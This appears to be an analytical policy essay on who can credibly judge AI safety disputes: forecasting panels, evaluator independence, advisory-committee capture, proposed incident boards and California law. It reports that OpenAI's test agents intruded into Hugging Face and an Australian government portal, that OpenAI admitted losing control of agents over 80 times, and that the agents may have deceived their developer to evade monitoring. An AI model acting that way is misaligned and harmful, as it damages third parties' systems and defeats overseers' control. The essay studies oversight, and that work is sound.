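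| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

Months of argument, with prizes for persuading others, barely narrowed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. Selection may explain part of the gap, since about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Time will not settle the matter either, because humanity's survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' extinction forecast over the experts' by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

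The tournament also included questions with earlier deadlines. In 2025 the institute checked 38 of them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both had badly underestimated AI progress. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%. An AI system won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025; superforecasters had given that timing a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

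The experts were clearly less wrong about AI, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because one trend, the rapid improvement of language models, drove all four outcomes. With each group's average probability applied to all four, the outcomes would favour the experts by about 41 to 1 if they were independent, but by only 2.5 to 1 if they amount to a single observation. The institute also found no relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their forecasts of long-term risk, so the better forecasters did not clearly side with either camp.

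Specialists made a similar mistake in biology. In the institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect that before 2030, but testers then found that a model released in April 2025 already matched such a team. This error is not direct evidence about whether the 1.5% estimate is right. But a regulator that relied on both the risk estimates and the expected date would have planned for a 0.3% risk until at least 2030, years after AI had reached that level.

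Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys its members repeatedly. It began with 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. The first rounds found no systematic differences between the four professions. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but when they disagreed, the experts usually expected faster progress. The public expected slower progress than either group.

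Some of the panel's questions have no outside fact to check, so an answer is right if it matches what other people say, as in a UMA vote. For example, members were asked what share of panellists would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for the world in 2030. On average, they expected 23% to choose rapid progress, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in weeks, and 28% to choose slow progress.

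### Credentials and past accuracy

Credentials are useful for deciding who should be on a panel. Someone who cannot read a system card critically will add little to a dispute about one, and the AI experts' smaller errors on AI benchmarks suggest that knowledge of the field helps. Credentials are a much weaker reason to give a professor more weight than a junior researcher once both are on the panel. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues asked experts to predict their own and one another's scores on test questions. The experts largely agreed about who would do best, but their rankings predicted the actual results poorly.

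Past accuracy is a better basis for weights when a panel decides many similar questions and soon learns the answers. The EU panel could build a record of its members' accuracy with little effort. If members privately forecast five evaluation results a month, each would have 120 scored forecasts by the end of a two-year term. For someone who is right 75% of the time, luck would typically shift a score based on 120 independent questions by about 4 percentage points, compared with 14 points for ten questions. Under the regulation's majority rule, every vote on an alert would still count equally, but members could see which colleagues had been reliable on a subject before they voted.

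The same record would help little with extinction or other rare disasters, where short-term accuracy has not distinguished the optimists from the pessimists. Averaging 0.38% and 3% would also hide the fact most relevant to a regulator, that two well-informed groups differ by a factor of eight. It would be more useful for the panel to report both figures with the reasons for them, and for the regulator to say which one it relied on.

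## How expert panels lose their independence

Even a well-chosen panel can give an interested party the verdict it wants. The party might control what the experts see, choose the experts, or offer them money and jobs. So far, AI developers have influenced outside experts mainly by controlling their access. The clearest evidence about appointments and money comes from US committees on cybersecurity and medicine.

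### Control of access

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of their work as well as their findings. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, in line with METR's policy, but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

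OpenAI decided that the investigation would cover 26 June to 13 July. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread and how well the company had investigated it. Much of the dispute about fault concerns those points. On 27 June, within the agreed dates, on-call staff decided to let the test continue, but the researchers had no mandate to judge that decision.

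OpenAI also controlled the evidence. The researchers could not search its systems directly, so they had to ask for data. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. To get through the records in time, they relied heavily on another OpenAI model that had taken part in the intrusion, and they said they could not rule out that it had misled them.

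The researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published version. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. According to a statement at the top of the public version, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

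Investigators also face a subtler pressure, because those who need another invitation have a reason to be tactful. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected their judgment during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, but the footnote is unusually direct evidence that control of access can influence a report even when no money changes hands.

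Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI objected to the whole arrangement. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they said that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". The investigation also fell short of METR's own standard. METR thinks outsiders should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not run the main model, and their investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

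The best reply is that OpenAI twice gave the researchers more access than it had promised. It had planned a single two-day visit, but when they noted gaps in the data, it invited them back, and later did so again. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. By the end they had about 1,300, most of them from a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board. They then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity.

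A company determined to hide what happened would probably not have done this. But if OpenAI had refused to extend the investigation, the public report would have been based on less than a quarter of those transcripts.

METR has also published findings unfavorable to OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026 after a three-week test with deep access, reported gaps in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. Control of access has therefore not stopped METR from publishing criticism. It more visibly affects which questions outsiders may investigate than how they answer them.

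### What embedded assessors may publish

In autumn 2026 two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies for longer periods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

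METR refuses payment for its independent assessments of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. This rule will be harder to apply to Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, because the consulting firm also sells services based on Anthropic's models. OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on "cool off" periods.

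Neither company can veto METR's conclusions, but both can remove information. Anthropic may require narrow redactions of sensitive material, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also notes. OpenAI may ask for redactions and a delay before publication. According to Apollo's description of its own terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

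Apollo also accepted a restriction on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a safety test was cut short, for example, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential. They help readers judge how much to trust a report, but a reader who learns that OpenAI declined to confirm something still does not know whether it was trivial or alarming.

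The two companies also differ in how much evaluators may see. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying defined questions about whether models try to undermine their developers' control. OpenAI chose which training run METR will examine first, but METR will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz likens its role to contract work. He welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

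A developer that cannot veto a report still has considerable power over the next one. Before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's comparison with supervisors embedded in banks is weak on this point, because a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. Apollo Research itself warned in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if they lack access and resources or their findings carry little weight in decisions.

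### Control of appointments

Governments can also steer a panel or abolish it. The US Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to study major cyberattacks. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* describes its members as experts from government and industry. The board had no power to issue subpoenas, but Microsoft cooperated with its review of a Chinese intrusion into the company's email service. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate.

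On the new administration's first day, in January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, saying it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. The Cyber Safety Review Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and did not finish. In May, four Democratic senators asked the department to bring the board back, according to MLex's *Democratic US senators call on DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board* (2025).

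This is better evidence that the board was fragile than that it was captured. Its authority came from an executive order, so officials could end an investigation without asking Congress or answering the board's findings. The evidence of capture is weak because the department dismissed every committee at once, and there is no sign that anyone wanted a particular verdict on Salt Typhoon. New governments also often choose new advisers.

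The replacement of the US vaccine advisory committee is much stronger evidence. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends which vaccines Americans should receive. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members, and two days later named eight replacements. In December the new committee voted 8–3 to stop recommending that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine.

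Kennedy said he was removing conflicts of interest, but Kanter and colleagues (2025) found in *JAMA* that the share of ACIP members reporting a conflict had already fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. These figures cover only disclosed conflicts, so the true share may be higher, but even a much higher share would not explain why he dismissed all 17 members. His department also justified the dismissals by saying that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. Staggered terms create that delay so that no single official can quickly change a committee's verdicts.

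The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups challenged the changes in court. In March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, suspended the appointments of 13 members and the votes of the reconstituted committee. He found that the government had probably broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a committee's membership to be fairly balanced. The preliminary ruling came nine months after the dismissals. If a court took that long over an AI safety panel, the developer might already have released the disputed model and replaced it.

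President Trump also removed every member of the National Science Board, which governs the main US agency for funding basic science. A letter published in May by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked why, and described a pattern of removing scientific and medical advisers.

The EU's Scientific Panel has a related weakness. Its members' terms all end together in 2028, so a Commission that disliked the panel's warnings could replace everyone then without dismissing anybody. Appointing half the panel each year would make that harder, with few drawbacks.

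### What drug regulation shows about money

The best evidence about financial ties comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its advisory committees of outside experts vote on questions such as whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The votes and many of the members' financial ties are public, so researchers can compare them.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest, and only 1% of the people involved withdrew. Excluding the voters with conflicts would usually have made the result less favourable to the drug but would not have changed the majority verdict at any meeting.

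Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analyzed a larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared the odds that members with and without financial ties would vote for the sponsor, the company seeking approval. The last column below converts her results into probabilities, assuming that a member without ties would support the sponsor half the time.

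| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to no ties | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The 1.16 result could easily be due to chance. The other two are statistically significant, but they do not prove that money changed anyone's vote. A company may hire experts who already like its products and would have voted for the drug anyway. This distinction matters less to someone choosing a panel, because the company can predict the member's vote in either case.

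One member with a tie to a drug's sponsor seldom decides a committee's vote. In a committee of 11 where the other members vote independently and each support the drug half the time, one member whose only tie is to the sponsor raises the chance of a favourable majority from 50% to about 52%. Three such members raise it to 57%, and one member from the sponsor's advisory board raises it to 58%. These small shifts help explain why Lurie and colleagues found a tendency to favour sponsors but no reversed verdicts. The risk of a changed verdict is greater on a small panel, or on one where most members have the same tie.

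Rewards may also come after the vote, when disclosure rules no longer apply. In *Hidden Conflicts?*, Piller (2018) followed 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on drugs it later approved. Over about four years, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competing companies, and seven received more than $1 million. Piller also found that 11 of 16 FDA medical examiners who had worked on the approvals and then left later worked for or advised companies they had recently regulated. These findings don't show that anyone promised a reward in advance. Companies naturally want to hire the leading specialists in a disease, who are also the people the FDA asks for advice. But an expert who knows how often such work follows could be influenced by the prospect of it, even without a promise.

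A captured committee does the most damage when the regulator follows its advice, and the FDA usually follows its advisory committees. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* that the agency's decisions matched 262 of 298 committee votes, or 88%. The FDA approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that committees supported. It also approved 20 of the 60 that they opposed, sometimes after the company had supplied more evidence, so a company that loses the committee's vote still has a reasonable chance of approval.

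An earlier count suggests the opposite. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the FDA disagreed with 22% of committee recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and was the stricter of the two in about three-quarters of those cases. The counts may conflict because the two teams treated later approvals differently. But an independent committee can't protect the public by itself if the agency is free to ignore it. In 2020, ten of the eleven voting members of an FDA committee voted against accepting a key trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as primary evidence that it worked, and the other voted uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following year, and three committee members resigned.

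### The small pool of AI evaluators

Pham-Kanter's results suggest that a tie to one company is more worrying than ties to several. By that standard METR looks fairly good, since The Decoder reports that it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If OpenAI stopped cooperating, METR would still have other developers to study.

However, an expert's ties to rival companies may offset each other less in AI than in drug approval. A drug company often loses sales when a rival's product wins approval, so an expert with ties to both has interests that partly cancel out. AI developers compete too, but many safety disputes concern practices they share. If a panel had to decide whether test environments are secure enough to contain AI agents, every large developer might prefer a lenient answer. In that case, working with all of them would not protect an evaluator from bias.

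Social ties are harder to count than payments. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. He argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but disclosure does not remove them, and few other organisations have the skill to replace METR.

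The same people also appear on public panels. The European Commission lists Wijk as a member of the EU's Scientific Panel, along with Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, another group that tests developers' models. Wijk was working at OpenAI's offices within two months of the start of his term. Panel members also helped the AI Office question OpenAI and Anthropic. Soon afterward, by mid-November, METR had people inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, and Apollo was starting work at OpenAI.

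Three members out of 60 cannot pass a qualified alert on their own, but they could have more influence in the group, normally of three, that reads a developer's confidential records. The obvious choices for that group are people who have investigated AI models, and some of them depend on developers for the access they need to do their usual work. It is unclear whether the EU's rule on members' contracts with AI providers covers an agreement between a developer and a member's employer.

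There is no evidence that any of the three has favoured a developer. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reports that Gleave signed a letter urging the US government to open an independent investigation of OpenAI, so OpenAI might reasonably object that he is biased against it. Excluding everyone with a connection to a developer or a public opinion about one would also remove many of the people best able to interpret the evidence. A more practical rule would let such people testify and answer questions, but bar them from acting as rapporteur or voting in disputes involving a company that gives their employer access.

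Evaluators' career prospects may become the larger problem as AI companies grow richer. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before making it an assessor. Goodfire reportedly declined, to its credit. But even an unpaid evaluator might soften its criticism of a company that could buy it or hire its staff. Making evaluators wait before joining a company they have assessed would reduce this temptation, but it would make recruiting harder for nonprofits that already pay less than the developers.

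### Investigators with legal powers

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal investigator for serious AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, question employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. Under the proposal, an investigation could begin only after defined triggers and could cover only the incident itself. The law would protect some confidential information, and a single agency would lead the investigation so that companies did not face several at once.

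Senator Ed Markey introduced a similar plan in September 2026. CyberScoop's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026) describes a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that could subpoena witnesses and would have a technical staff of engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. The president would appoint its five members to five-year terms with Senate approval, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The board could examine near misses, but it would not assign legal fault or liability.

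A subpoena would deal directly with the problem of access. Investigators could have asked why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June, even if the company wanted that question out of scope, without worrying about being invited back. The idea predates the AI cases. In January 2024, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council told senators discussing the Cyber Safety Review Board that a subpoena was a "basic and useful mechanism" where companies had profits to protect (The Washington Times, 2024). Another witness disagreed. The Microsoft review shows that cooperation is sometimes enough, but it depended on the company choosing to cooperate.

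Markey's board might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. It would mainly review attacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, and a private company that hosts AI models may not qualify as either. The board might not cover an incident in Australia for the same reason. According to CyberScoop, in June OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by the country's social services agency. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian prime minister said that the company notified his government only on 10 September, by writing to a general email inbox. The board could cover both cases if its reviews were triggered by what an AI agent did rather than by whose system it entered.

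The rule against assigning fault may encourage employees to speak more openly, provided the board's findings cannot be used to punish them or their company. US law already keeps NTSB accident reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. But the board would settle only what happened and perhaps what might happen next, so someone else would have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its safety framework or accepted too much risk.

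Legal powers would not remove the other threats to independence. The NTSB lets manufacturers and airlines take part in its investigations because they understand their own equipment best, but RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (1999) warned that this creates conflicts of interest when the same companies expect lawsuits. An AI board would need similar help from developers to read their logs and run their models. It would also have to recruit from the same small pool of staff as METR and Apollo. The Washington Times noted a similar problem at the Cyber Safety Review Board, since security specialists often move between government and private firms.

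Fixed terms may offer less protection than they seem. The NTSB has the same structure that Markey proposes, with five members, five-year terms and a limit of three from any party. The law allows the president to remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump nevertheless removed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, without publicly giving any such reason. A president who wanted to protect a favoured AI developer could try to remove members of an AI board in the same way. Spreading appointments among the president, Congress and an outside scientific body would make it harder for one official to control the board, although the US constitution limits who may appoint officials with significant legal powers. An advisory board could draw its appointments from a wider range of sources but would lose the power to issue subpoenas.

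Such a board now has support from members of both parties. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November on a proposal made amid a series of technology outages. Bipartisan support gives this bill a better chance than Markey's, and a board created by law would be harder to abolish than one created by executive order. But ACIP also existed under federal law, and one official still replaced all its members. To protect the board's independence, the bill would also need to restrict the removal of members.

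Democrats and Republicans still disagree about how much new law AI requires. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the federal government was not enforcing existing laws.

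## How courts decide AI safety disputes

Courts can already demand documents and testimony, a power Markey's proposed board would need, and they can decide who broke the law and order a remedy. But judges cannot open an investigation themselves, so their role depends largely on who may sue and under which law.

### Who can bring a case

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) applies its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its published framework, fails to report a serious incident or makes a false statement about its compliance. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty. Employees who assess or manage serious risks can bring their own lawsuits if the company punishes them for reporting a danger or a violation.

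The Midas Project could therefore accuse OpenAI of violating its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, but could not ask a judge to impose the penalty. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws. No public ruling has followed, so the meaning of the disputed safeguards entry is still unsettled.

If the attorney general had sued, the outcome might have depended on which part of SB 53 he invoked. The rule against false statements excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, which would have helped OpenAI defend its claim to have complied. That excuse does not cover breaking the framework, so a judge who preferred the literal reading could have found a violation even if OpenAI sincerely believed its own reading. But judges tend to interpret penalty laws narrowly, and the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

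The penalty is also small. For a model that would earn $1 billion in its first year, a ten-day delay would cost about $27 million, so a developer would have to expect about 27 maximum penalties before waiting became cheaper. SB 53 does not specify whether each day or each missing safeguard counts as a separate violation, so a court would have to decide that too.

A judge also cannot use SB 53 to rule that a framework is too weak. Developers choose their own risk thresholds, and they can change the framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the law basically required developers to have "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than the one Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

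California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general seek penalties and court orders against unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Private parties can sue under it only if they lost money or property because of the practice, and they can't claim damages. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under this law in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

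The groups may be able to show a loss, because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to counter a harmful practice. Getting the order they want is harder, because California judges may decline to issue an order that would put them in charge of a complicated area of public policy, and freezing the work of five AI companies would probably do that.

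### Why the July intrusion was not a reportable incident

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

The definition has four parts, and three of them require serious harm. One is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury." Another covers stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) if someone is hurt as a result. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face intrusion had no reported casualties and no reported damage on that scale.

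The remaining part applies even if no one is injured, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to elicit that behaviour. The exclusion might not have applied, because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, not their willingness to deceive the company. Someone would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, when they may only have exploited a software flaw, and that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

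OpenAI asked California in August to extend its AI law to models still in training or testing, and to conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That wording would clearly have covered the intrusion. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, objected that the added costs would fall hardest on smaller developers.

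A wider reporting duty would not have informed the public sooner in this case, because OpenAI disclosed its role a day after finding the evidence. It would matter more when a company wants to keep an incident quiet. But the reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders would see only an annual summary without company names.

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On 18 November his office was still only recommending broader incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). It also proposed independent testing throughout a model's development and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. Newsom had already signed two related bills, one on organisations that verify AI safety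 and one creating a register of AI auditors, but neither amends the incident definition.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a first step that gathers evidence for later laws. That is a reasonable aim for a legislature, but it means a court applying the law today can answer few of the questions people disagree about.

### Getting the evidence

On 3 August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI about the intrusion. They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of records, protect whistleblowers and stop the kind of hacking test that had led to the intrusion. The letter could not force OpenAI to stop the tests. But they also warned the company that lawsuits might follow, and judges can punish a party that destroys evidence after such a warning.

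The letter also stated as fact that the agents had been trying to steal an answer key. Outside researchers rejected that motive two weeks later. In court, OpenAI could have challenged the claim before it counted against the company.

California did not sign the letter, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further. He opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, four months after the intrusion. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of every incident it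 knew about. OpenAI's spokesperson told Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

If the allegation is true, a subpoena is weaker than supporters of a federal AI investigator might hope, because a company can give an inadequate answer and wait for a judge to order a better one. According to the complaint, OpenAI did admit to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

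The lawsuit gives the state stronger tools. During discovery, each side can demand documents, send written questions and question witnesses under oath. The state could ask, for example, why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI can withhold confidential legal advice, and the judge can keep its trade secrets out of public view. If the company defies an order to hand over evidence, the judge can fine it or treat a disputed fact as proved. The other three adjudicators have no comparable power unless a law grants it.

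### What the claimant has to prove

In most civil cases, the claimant must show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. Lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, a standard that would be very hard to meet for a disputed forecast about an AI model.

The civil standard applies to each part of a claim separately, so a claimant can win even when the whole claim is probably false. Suppose a claimant must prove that a test was careless and that the carelessness caused the damage. If each is 60% likely and the two are independent, the claimant wins, although the chance that both are true is only 36%. In practice the parts of a claim are often related, which makes it more likely that both are true.

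Under SB 53's whistleblower rules, an employee must first show that reporting a danger more likely than not contributed to their dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a tougher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

Bonta's suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right the whole public shares, mostly used for things like blocked roads and pollution. The state will argue that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet. OpenAI can reply that a risk of future hacking is too indefinite to count and that one company's testing did not create it. A judge would probably decide the case without a jury, because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the state can seek Unfair Competition Law penalties without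 one. Judges also decide nuisance suits that seek only to end the danger.

Negligence requires a court to decide how much risk is acceptable. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution and

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that securing a test environment would delay a model by ten days, at a cost of $27 million, and that an escape could do $1 billion of damage. An expert who puts the chance of that at 1% implies an expected loss of $10 million, so skipping the precaution was reasonable. An expert who puts it at 10% implies $100 million, so skipping it was negligent. The dividing line is 2.7%.

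Judges usually give juries a vaguer instruction, to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. But the formula shows why a court cannot avoid the experts' disagreement about probabilities. The formula also leaves out the view that nobody should impose a risk of mass death on others, however large the benefit.

Courts usually judge safety decisions after an accident, when the harm is easy to imagine. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked people about a city's decision not to pay for flood protection. Of the participants who judged the precaution before any flood, 24% thought it was worthwhile. Of those told that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent for omitting it. This hindsight bias could lead a court to blame an AI developer for an accident that was hard to foresee.

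The burden of proof can matter more than the evidence. If a claimant in California shows that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In an AI case, that would put the burden on the developer, but the rule applies only to products, and courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is one.

PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state sued on 1 June, seeking damages, court orders and up to $10,000 per violation. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, two of the ten counts concern product liability, which can make a company pay for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The Florida Attorney General's complaint also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. According to Barmann,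 the case was still among OpenAI's legal problems in mid-November. Because the case is about harm to ChatGPT's users, even a complete victory for Florida would reveal little about OpenAI's duties to a company like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked before anyone had bought the model.

### How judges screen experts

Each side in an American lawsuit normally hires its own experts. In federal courts, the judge decides under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence whether the jury may hear them. The side offering an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether a method can be tested, has been reviewed by other scientists and is accepted in its field, along with its error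 rate and the standards that control its use.

Much AI safety evidence would do badly on these criteria. Suppose an expert testified that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The opposing lawyer could point out that OpenAI had no robust test for that ability, so nobody knew the error rate of the proxy tests. An expert who testified that the model had the ability would face the same objection. If the judge excluded both experts, the party with the burden of proof would lose for lack of evidence, even if its claim about the model was true.

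Many judges have struggled with the scientific ideas behind the rule. Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). Only about one in twenty clearly understood what it means for a theory to be scientifically testable, and about as few understood error rates. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave 144 Florida judges a description of a psychological study that an expert wanted to present. Some versions had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group, but the judges were about as likely to admit the flawed versions as the sound one.

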